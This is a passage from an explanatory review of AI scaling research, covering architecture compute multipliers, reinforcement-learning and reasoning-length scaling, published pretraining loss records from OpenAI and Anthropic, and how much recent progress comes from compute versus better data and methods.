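The multipliers for growth and the boundary operator rise with compute, as expected if the exponent is larger. The multipliers for separate weights and extra depth stay flat or fall slightly. The looped model's multiplier over a standard transformer rises from about 1.10 to 1.26, nearly the same as for the boundary operator with one pass, so looping two passes adds almost nothing on its own.

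With the boundary operator, separate weights and growth combined, the multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55. The fitted exponent was 0.1168, compared with 0.1113 for the standard transformer. Halving the reducible loss would take about 380 times the compute instead of 510. The savings in measured training time were similar, so the extra steps didn't cancel out the gain.

Chen and colleagues tested whether deeper models used their extra layers by decoding a prediction after each layer and finding where it came close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOP, this happened at layer 20 in a deep standard transformer, layer 24 in one with the boundary operator, and layer 36 in one that had also grown. This fits their explanation, though a prediction close to the final one can still change in later layers.

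Looping was more useful when training data was scarce. In one experiment, researchers trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Larger models began to memorise the text, but extra loops added depth without adding parameters that could store it. As compute increased, the best number of loops rose from about one to seven. Looped models matched the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer while using 2.2 times less compute.

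Chen and colleagues then tested the combined design on a larger scale with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered set of educational web text. The multiplier was about 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP. They trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest amount of compute in their fits. Their curves gave a multiplier of 1.8 at that scale and 2.7 when extended to 10^25 FLOP.

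The 7.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.387 on CORE, a set of 22 language tasks on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. GPT-3 13B scored 0.385 with about 19 times as much compute. The architecture can't account for most of this difference. The curves for CORE suggest that a standard transformer trained the same way would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match GPT-3 models of various sizes. The rest must come from other changes since 2020, including better training data.

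### Looping in mixture-of-experts models

*SMELT* found a similar gain with a different design. It compared ordinary mixture-of-experts models with models that run the middle half of their layers twice. Extra passes normally take more compute, so the looped models were narrower and had more experts, which kept compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long contexts nearly equal. Both models in each of the 96 pairs were trained on the same text, and the largest had 54 billion parameters.

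At 10^20 FLOP, looping saved 6.8 to 10.0% of the compute, depending on the share of inactive parameters. At 10^21 FLOP, it saved 14.7 to 18.0%. The fitted exponent was 0.250 for looped models and 0.237 for ordinary ones.

The *SMELT* result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that looping alone adds little when training text is plentiful. But as Wang points out, the looped models in *SMELT* also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the result applies to looping and these changes combined.

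The multiplier formula puts all these results on the same scale. The last column shows how much the multiplier would grow with each tenfold increase in the old design's compute if both designs had the same floor.

| Change | Old exponent | New exponent | Growth per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 | 0.093 | 90% |
| Early to modern transformer | 0.089 | 0.093 | 10% |
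| Ordinary to looped mixture of experts | 0.237 | 0.250 | 13% |
| Standard to growing transformer | 0.1113 | 0.1168 | 11% |

The move from LSTMs to transformers changes the exponent much more than the other three changes do. Those three differences are about the same size, but Gundlach and colleagues treat the first as no change in the exponent, while the papers on the other two present theirs as improvements. Whether such a small difference is real depends on the quality of each comparison.

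Even if a difference of this size is real, it would also take a long time to matter. If compute grows fivefold a year, the growing transformer's advantage increases by only about 7 to 8% a year.

### Could tuning explain the difference?

If researchers tune one architecture less well at large sizes, its loss will fall more slowly and its exponent will look smaller. For example, the same architecture can have half the exponent under Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data as it has under Chinchilla's. Under Kaplan's rule, training data grows as compute to the power 0.27. With the original Chinchilla data exponent of 0.28, the loss due to limited data then falls only as compute to the power 0.27 × 0.28, or 0.076. With the best split, the compute exponent is about 0.154.

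Chen and colleagues were unusually careful about this. They tuned each architecture separately at a small size, found its best ratio of tokens to parameters at five compute budgets, and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow. The best ratio was 5 tokens per parameter for the standard transformer and 6 to 8 for the others. Random variation seems too small to matter, since two runs of the same standard model differed by only 0.0003 in loss.

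The gain still depended heavily on tuning. When models with the boundary operator used the standard transformer's base settings, the multiplier no longer rose with scale. This could explain why earlier studies missed the effect, but an unnoticed tuning error could also create a false one. The study fitted its learning-rate rule on models of about 200 to 330 million parameters and applied it to standard transformers of up to 1.8 billion. If the rule suited those larger models less well, the other designs would appear to have a better exponent.

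They checked some of these possibilities, but didn't adjust the batch size. Scaling two further settings changed the standard transformer's compute needs by at most about 3%, much less than the 12% rise in the boundary operator's multiplier. The boundary operator's gain became constant when they increased only width, so it changes the exponent only when models get deeper as they grow.

### Could the floor or the range explain it?

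Chen and colleagues estimated the floor from the standard transformer's losses and used it for every architecture. The multipliers up to 10^20 FLOP don't depend on this choice, because they come from comparing compute at equal measured losses. The floor matters for interpreting the rise and extending it to larger scales.

A slightly lower floor for the growing transformer could produce the same rise without any change in the exponent. The losses reported for the standard transformer imply a floor near 1.7. If so, a floor about 0.05 lower for the growing transformer would be enough to raise the multiplier from 1.30 to 1.55. In theory both architectures should approach the same floor, since it reflects the unpredictability of the text, but data over this range can't confirm that. The two explanations also have different consequences at larger scales, because the formula for M holds only when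 the floors are the same.

*SMELT* instead fits a separate floor for each architecture, and the looped models' floor came out 0.005 higher. Raising a fitted floor usually raises the fitted exponent too, so this may account for part of the exponent gap. The higher floor also slows the predicted growth of the advantage. For models with 97% of their parameters inactive, the savings correspond to multipliers of 1.07 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.17 at 10^21 and 1.24 at 10^22, so growth per tenfold increase in compute falls from 9% to 6%. If the difference in floors were real, ordinary models would eventually overtake looped ones. The paper attributes the difference to fitting error, which is reasonable.

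The narrow range of scales tested is a bigger weakness. At 10^22 FLOP, about five times the largest measured run, the 95% interval for the saving in *SMELT* already extends from 0 to 51%. Chen and colleagues' figure of 2.7 is for a scale 100,000 times larger than their largest direct comparison.

Their 7.4-billion-parameter run only partly closes this gap. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast, so the growing transformer kept improving at least as fast as expected. But they didn't train a standard transformer at the same scale, so the multiplier of 1.8 compares two fitted curves, only one of which they tested there. With a loss floor near 1.7, an error of 0.03 would correspond to roughly 1.4 times the compute, which is fairly large for a comparison with a multiplier of 1.8. If a standard transformer also did better than forecast, the real multiplier could be well below 1.8.

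### Do the gains carry over to harder tasks?

A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee better performance when the architecture changes. In the study by Tay and colleagues, three models reached the same pretraining loss of 1.61. After further training, the plain transformer scored 78.3 on the SuperGLUE tasks. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the input as it passes through the network, scored 68.0, and MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. The researchers suggest that designs without ordinary attention have trouble comparing two pieces of text in the input, which many of these tasks require. A link function fitted to one architecture can therefore badly mispredict another's scores.

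The newer designs stay closer to the standard transformer, and their gains seem to carry over to downstream tasks. Chen and colleagues found that growing models predicted the right answers to CORE questions slightly better than their pretraining loss would suggest. The gains varied across tasks, and some of the largest were in reading comprehension and in a task that requires closing nested brackets in the right order.

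*SMELT* tested this by using the ordinary models to fit sigmoids that predict benchmark scores from loss, then applying them to the looped models. The looped models scored higher than their loss predicted. They beat their ordinary counterparts on MMLU in 29 of the 30 pairs in which the ordinary model scored well above chance. The advantage was largest on code, and it grew with the length of the text and the number of solved examples in the prompt. Pretraining loss may understate the benefit of these designs on some kinds of harder task.

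However, MMLU and most CORE tasks are easy for today's best models, and neither study tested research-level mathematics or software tasks that take hours. A larger exponent for pretraining loss might help more on long tasks, where errors compound. But it might matter less than later training, which none of these comparisons included.

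## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems instead of predicting text. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. These changes have greatly raised scores on hard tasks, even where pretraining loss has hardly changed.

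### How a model learns from rewards

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical method in its maths experiments. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so each right solution gets a weight of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5.

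If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 are right. When the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of getting a mixed group is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Reinforcement learning on very hard problems is therefore slow to start, and it speeds up once the model begins to solve some of them.

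### Equal losses, unequal scores

The clearest evidence that loss does not capture these gains comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) released the losses of Anthropic's Claude models and discussed those that OpenAI had published two weeks earlier. The table compares some of these losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures are as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

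| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Implied ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 2% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 35% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 68% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 4% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 26% |

To show what the index points mean, the last column estimates ARC-AGI scores from the ECI's curve for that benchmark. It assumes that the AECI uses the same scale as the ECI (both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130). The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

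From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.2% while the AECI rose by 22 points. The two can diverge because pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. Two products built on the same pretrained model therefore have the same loss, however differently they perform.

GPT-4.5 is a better test because its loss does differ from o3's. Its loss is 3% lower, but it scores 12 points lower on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but the third-highest AECI score. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit.

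Loss still seems useful for comparing models with similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. This is only one pair of models, but it is consistent with Kaplan's view that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, the link between loss and performance seems unstable over time. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began falling several times faster in early 2026, but the rise in ECI scores did not speed up as much.

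The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, because o1 and o3 also write far more before answering than GPT-4o does, and so use more compute on each question. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives an example in which reinforcement learning improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but helped much more by letting the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. The Claude figures are consistent with this. The AECI rose by 2.9 points from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6, and by 7.6 points from 3.6 to 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Other changes to later training probably contributed too, and the table doesn't include the cost of any of these changes.

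In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI used a small set of test text, and that its loss figures may not correct for a change in how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The token change shouldn't affect this comparison, which starts with GPT-4o. The small test set could make the difference between 0.904 and 0.902 unreliable, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

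Progress on the public index also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI didn't preview o1 until that September.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores grow with reinforcement-learning compute. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They fitted this formula:

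R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate (the share of solutions that are right) after training with compute C. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and the curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula simplifies to

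A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

The remaining distance to the ceiling eventually falls as a power law with exponent B. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. At that value, a model has 20% of its total gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so most of the improvement occurs over a fourfold increase in compute. This exponent is much larger than those for pretraining loss, but the improvement stops at a ceiling that can be well below a perfect score.

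To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results from there to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000.

An ordinary power law did much worse than the S-shaped formula. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the power law predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and 74% when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000. The S-shaped formula gave 64.5% for both ranges, and the real curve levelled off near 65%. Across three repeats of one training setup, the fitted ceilings varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

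The extrapolations reached only two to three times the compute used in the fits, though, and the held-out test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, an American maths contest for school students, also rose. But with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method. Khatri and colleagues could raise it in several ways:

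- Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one early version of the method.
- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling.
- Larger batches had the same effect, with slower early progress and a higher final score.
- Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model, and overtook its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

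Many other choices, such as how to average the training signal over solutions, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A developer who compares methods only in short runs can pick the wrong one, as with the crossing lines for pretraining.

More recent work is less encouraging about prediction. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of reasoning to derive two approximate laws, one an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute and the other a straight line. When these curves were fitted to the early part of training, their accuracy in predicting later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. So there is good evidence that performance under a stable training method follows a predictable curve on problems like those used in training, but much less evidence that it does on other tasks.

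### Learning new methods or choosing better ones

Cheng and colleagues also theorize that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often it chooses each strategy.

Training a model to choose better strategies can raise its scores a lot, even if it carries out each strategy no better than before. Suppose a model picks a good strategy 10% of the time and succeeds with it 90% of the time, while its other strategies work 5% of the time. It solves 13.5% of the problems. If training makes it pick the good strategy 80% of the time, it solves 73%. This would help explain how two models with the same pretraining loss can have such different scores.

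Cheng and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training on 48,000 maths problems. They collected 16 answers per question from each version and grouped the answers by strategy. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy in all 16 answers.

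However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's answers to the same question. The original model may already have been able to use these strategies, since a model with a 5% chance of using a strategy in any given answer has a 44% chance of never using it in 16 answers.

Tests with many attempts also gave mixed results. Most often, especially in maths, training raised the share of problems solved on one attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. According to the theory, this happens because training narrows the choice of strategies, and some problems need a strategy that has become very unlikely. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

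Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can solve in practice, at least within a thousand attempts. These experiments lasted only 200 training steps, compared with more than 7,000 in Khatri and colleagues' largest runs, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training might add.

### The cost of longer reasoning

Developers often show the benefit of longer reasoning by plotting accuracy against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a graph means that each further point of accuracy requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress.

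The chart that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024 is a good example. By Ord's reading, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% as OpenAI increased the compute used per answer by a factor of 100. If T is the number of reasoning tokens as a multiple of the starting amount, and the line is straight,

accuracy = 20% + 30 points × log₁₀(T)

Solving for T gives

T = 10^((accuracy − 20)/30)

with accuracy in percent. Every ten points therefore takes about 2.15 times as many tokens.

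| Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens added for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1× | |
| 30% | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| 40% | 4.6× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 10× | 5.4× |
| 60% | 22× | 12× |
| 70% | 46× | 25× |
| 80% | 100× | 54× |

The last ten percentage points of accuracy take more tokens than all the earlier points combined. If an answer at 20% accuracy costs one cent, then an answer at 80% accuracy costs a dollar, and the cost per correct answer rises from 5 cents to $1.25. Compute can rise even faster than the token count, because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer.

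AIME is no longer a hard test for the best models, but the same arithmetic applies to any straight line on this kind of graph, using that line's slope. If a newer model gained 60 points per tenfold increase in tokens instead of 30, ten more points would take about 1.5 times as many tokens.

Ord finds that a rise from 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute is fairly common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost the same pattern on another version of AIME, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. Some other combinations of model and benchmark had a flatter slope or stopped improving before 80%. The straight line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it can't be extended to 100%.

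A capability index can also leave out this cost. The ECI counts only a model's highest score on each benchmark, so two models with the same index score could cost very different amounts to run at that level.

### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord argues that reinforcement learning needs even larger increases in compute than longer reasoning does for the same gain. A second chart in the o1 announcement plots AIME accuracy against training compute. Accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the compute, a slope roughly half that of the reasoning chart. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

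Comparisons between models gave a similar result. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. The extra training was well worth its cost for a company with many users, because the company pays for training once but for reasoning tokens with every answer.

Ord compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Ord cites two estimates that matching such a step with longer reasoning would take about 1,000 times the compute per answer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer reasoning does for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000², or a million, times the compute.

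Ord argues that reinforcement learning helped so much despite its poor returns because developers started with very little of it, so multiplying it by ten hardly changed total training compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase affects that total if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
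| 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× |

Some evidence supports the low starting point. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. By July 2025, according to a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might be affordable, but that cheap gains would then end and further progress from compute would come mainly from longer reasoning.

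Ord also suggests that the returns are poor because reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 12,000 tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. That result carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model had a 1% chance of success.

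### How well the argument holds up

The argument about the low starting point is convincing, since it is mostly arithmetic. The million-fold estimate is much weaker because it combines two rough conversion rates, and a small error in either changes the result greatly. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning, instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from a million to about 32,000. The slopes also come mostly from one company's charts of one benchmark, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original two charts.

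Khatri and colleagues' results cast doubt on any fixed exchange rate. Llama 4 Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the compute, so better pretraining can reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs. Improvements to the method can also raise the performance ceiling. But their curves support Ord in one respect, because extra compute eventually brings almost no improvement when the model, problems and method stay the same.

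The information argument is also largely inconclusive, because some information is far more useful than the rest. One bit about whether the model's proof worked can be more useful than many bits about which synonym an author chose. The AECI rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, and Ord thinks OpenAI used much less compute for o3's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining.

Progress since October 2025 has also been faster than Ord's conclusion suggests. On the AECI, according to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, 27 points above o3, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. A million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute can't explain this, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP in total, only about ten times Ord's figure for the pretraining compute of models in 2025.

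These results don't show that Ord's slopes were wrong, because developers changed much more than the amount of reinforcement learning. In particular, Ord had described pretraining as stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall quickly again in 2026. The slopes may have been about right for the methods of 2024 and 2025, but they were a poor guide to how fast AI would improve once the methods and pretrained models got better.

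## How much of recent progress comes from more compute

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more compute with the same methods, which moves the model along a scaling curve, or by improving the methods or the data, which shifts the curve. The compute multiplier expresses the second kind of improvement as an equivalent increase in compute, so the two can be compared. Suppose a company trains a new model with five times the compute of the last one, and better methods make each operation do the work of three old ones. The loss then falls as far as it would have with 15 times the compute and the old methods. Researchers call the product of the two factors effective compute. Since the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, which attributes 59% of the gain in this example to compute and 41% to methods.

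Outsiders rarely know either factor for the leading models, because companies seldom publish how much compute a model took.

### OpenAI's record

The table shows part of OpenAI's record. The figures come from 机器之心 and, for the two oldest models, from overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
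| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

As thezvi points out, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the released models and put the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

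Steady growth in compute can't produce a bend like this. Under a power law, each doubling of compute removes the same share of the loss above the floor, so the loss should fall by less each year.

The slow years are at least as surprising as the fast ones. If the exponent is 1/6, fivefold growth in compute removes about 24% of the reducible loss each year. The irreducible loss for OpenAI's models must be below 0.732, because one of them has reached that loss. At a loss of 0.90, at least 0.168 was therefore still reducible, and the loss should have fallen by at least 0.04 in a year. A fall of 0.022 corresponds to compute growth of at most 2.3-fold a year, or 4.1-fold if the exponent is 0.10. These limits apply to effective compute, so they include any benefit from better methods. OpenAI's pretraining compute was probably growing much more slowly than the industry's overall use of compute.

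### A backlog of delayed gains

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that fits this well. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. In gw's account, OpenAI could then use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime for a few larger training runs. gw thinks the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for these runs, since outside estimates suggest the largest ones take three to four months. gw isn't certain of this account, but criticises METR for not treating it as the default explanation.

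If gw is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's lines. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.23 in four years, or 0.057 a year. The rate since February 2026 is 2.7 times that average, which is still fast but much less than seven times. That rate should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to thezvi. If Spud was the model that became GPT-5.5, two years of research only brought OpenAI back to the loss it had reached in early 2025 with the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the fall in loss came later, so the larger runs that followed, or newer research, must account for more of it than the research backlog does.

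### Could the measurements be misleading?

thezvi reports that Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it. There are several ways it could be partly true.

One possible cause is the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise could have hidden a real improvement in GPT-4o and made progress in the slow years look slower than it was. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

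The test text could matter more, because it is all code. A model trained on a larger share of code would predict it better without necessarily getting better at other text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as evidence that pretraining is still improving, but also expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

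Details of the training recipe also affect the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues against a limit based on loss by listing changes that could raise a model's pretraining loss without making the finished product worse, such as reducing the learning rate differently at the end of training or adding other training objectives. OpenAI had no reason to inflate its losses in 2024 or 2025, but it could have made such changes for other reasons.

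Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would answer most of the question, because a model that improved only through more compute would stay on the old curve, while one with better methods would fall below it.

### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's losses show a much smaller change of pace. The yearly rates in this table follow from the losses that 机器之心 lists.

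| Models | Period | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | June 2024 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 6% |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 9% |
| Unreleased models | August to November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 20% |

Released models have improved since April at about the same rate as in 2023 and early 2024, although 机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. The unreleased models improved faster, but there are only three of them, covering three months.

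Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had the same loss as 3.5 Sonnet. Loss then fell by 15% from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the companies measure loss on different text and in different units, and the lowest loss they could reach probably differs too. But we would expect similar falls if OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up, and the similarity makes a pure measurement artefact less likely.

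Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

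The statement is about single training runs. Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Fable 5.2 could be one. The figure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

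### How little the loss alone reveals

It seems as if it should be possible to convert Anthropic's 15% fall in loss into an amount of compute. If E is the floor and γ the compute exponent, the growth in effective compute from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 is

((0.279 − E) / (0.237 − E))^(1/γ)

Nobody knows the loss floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki names this as one of four challenges in using loss as a shared limit. The floors in the next table are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the floor's value matters.

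| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, exponent 1/6 | Growth in effective compute, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7× | 5.1× |
| 0.10 | 5.0× | 14× |
| 0.15 | 11× | 51× |
| 0.20 | 95× | about 2,000× |

With an exponent of 1/6, the same fall in loss could mean 2.7 times the effective compute or 95 times. Over the 21 months between the two models, that is growth of anywhere from about 1.8-fold to 14-fold a year. The only firm limit is that the floor must be below 0.225, the loss of Anthropic's best unreleased model, so even 95 isn't the maximum. (The largest figure in the table is unlikely, because fits with a high floor usually also have a high exponent.)

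The share of the improvement attributed to compute also depends on the floor. Assume further that Anthropic used ten times as much compute for Fable 5.2 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a floor of 0.20 and an exponent of 1/6, better methods and data would have contributed a factor of 9.5, almost as much as compute. With a floor of 0.15, nearly all the improvement would come from compute. With a floor of 0.10, the methods would have had to become half as efficient, which is hard to believe. A published loss curve can rule out some combinations like this, but dividing the improvement between compute and better methods and data also requires knowing how much compute each model used.

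### Data and model design in a controlled experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided the problem by training their own models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and the latest is Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

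The comparison used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. Runs were repeated with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent. A formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so newer recipes didn't need newer data to work. If the gains multiply, together they equal a 44-fold increase in compute over the six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

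A 1.9-fold yearly gain in efficiency looks modest next to fivefold yearly growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, it would account for 28% of the growth in effective compute, and compute itself would account for the other 72%. That split would apply to the leading models only if efficiency gains were as large at their scale, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Patel and Han think the gain from data may shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can learn from much more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat. They also suspect that the experiment understates the value of model design. Much of that research made very large training runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing the memory it needs, and those problems don't arise in runs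 this small.

Another effect works in the opposite direction, because the experiment measures the benefit of better text but little of the benefit of more text, which would be very large at the scale of a leading model. With 10^19 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the best model has about 290 million parameters and trains on 5.8 billion tokens, so even the 2019 text, OpenWebText, is large enough to train it without repetition. With 10^26 FLOP, the best model would need 18 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 passes over OpenWebText.

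The finding that data mattered more than model design is fairly convincing for small models on easy tests. That isn't enough to apply the two multipliers to models trained with millions of times as much compute, particularly since Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains from architecture grow with scale. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic data, which they consider crucial to whether the gains from data can continue.

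### What the capability indices add

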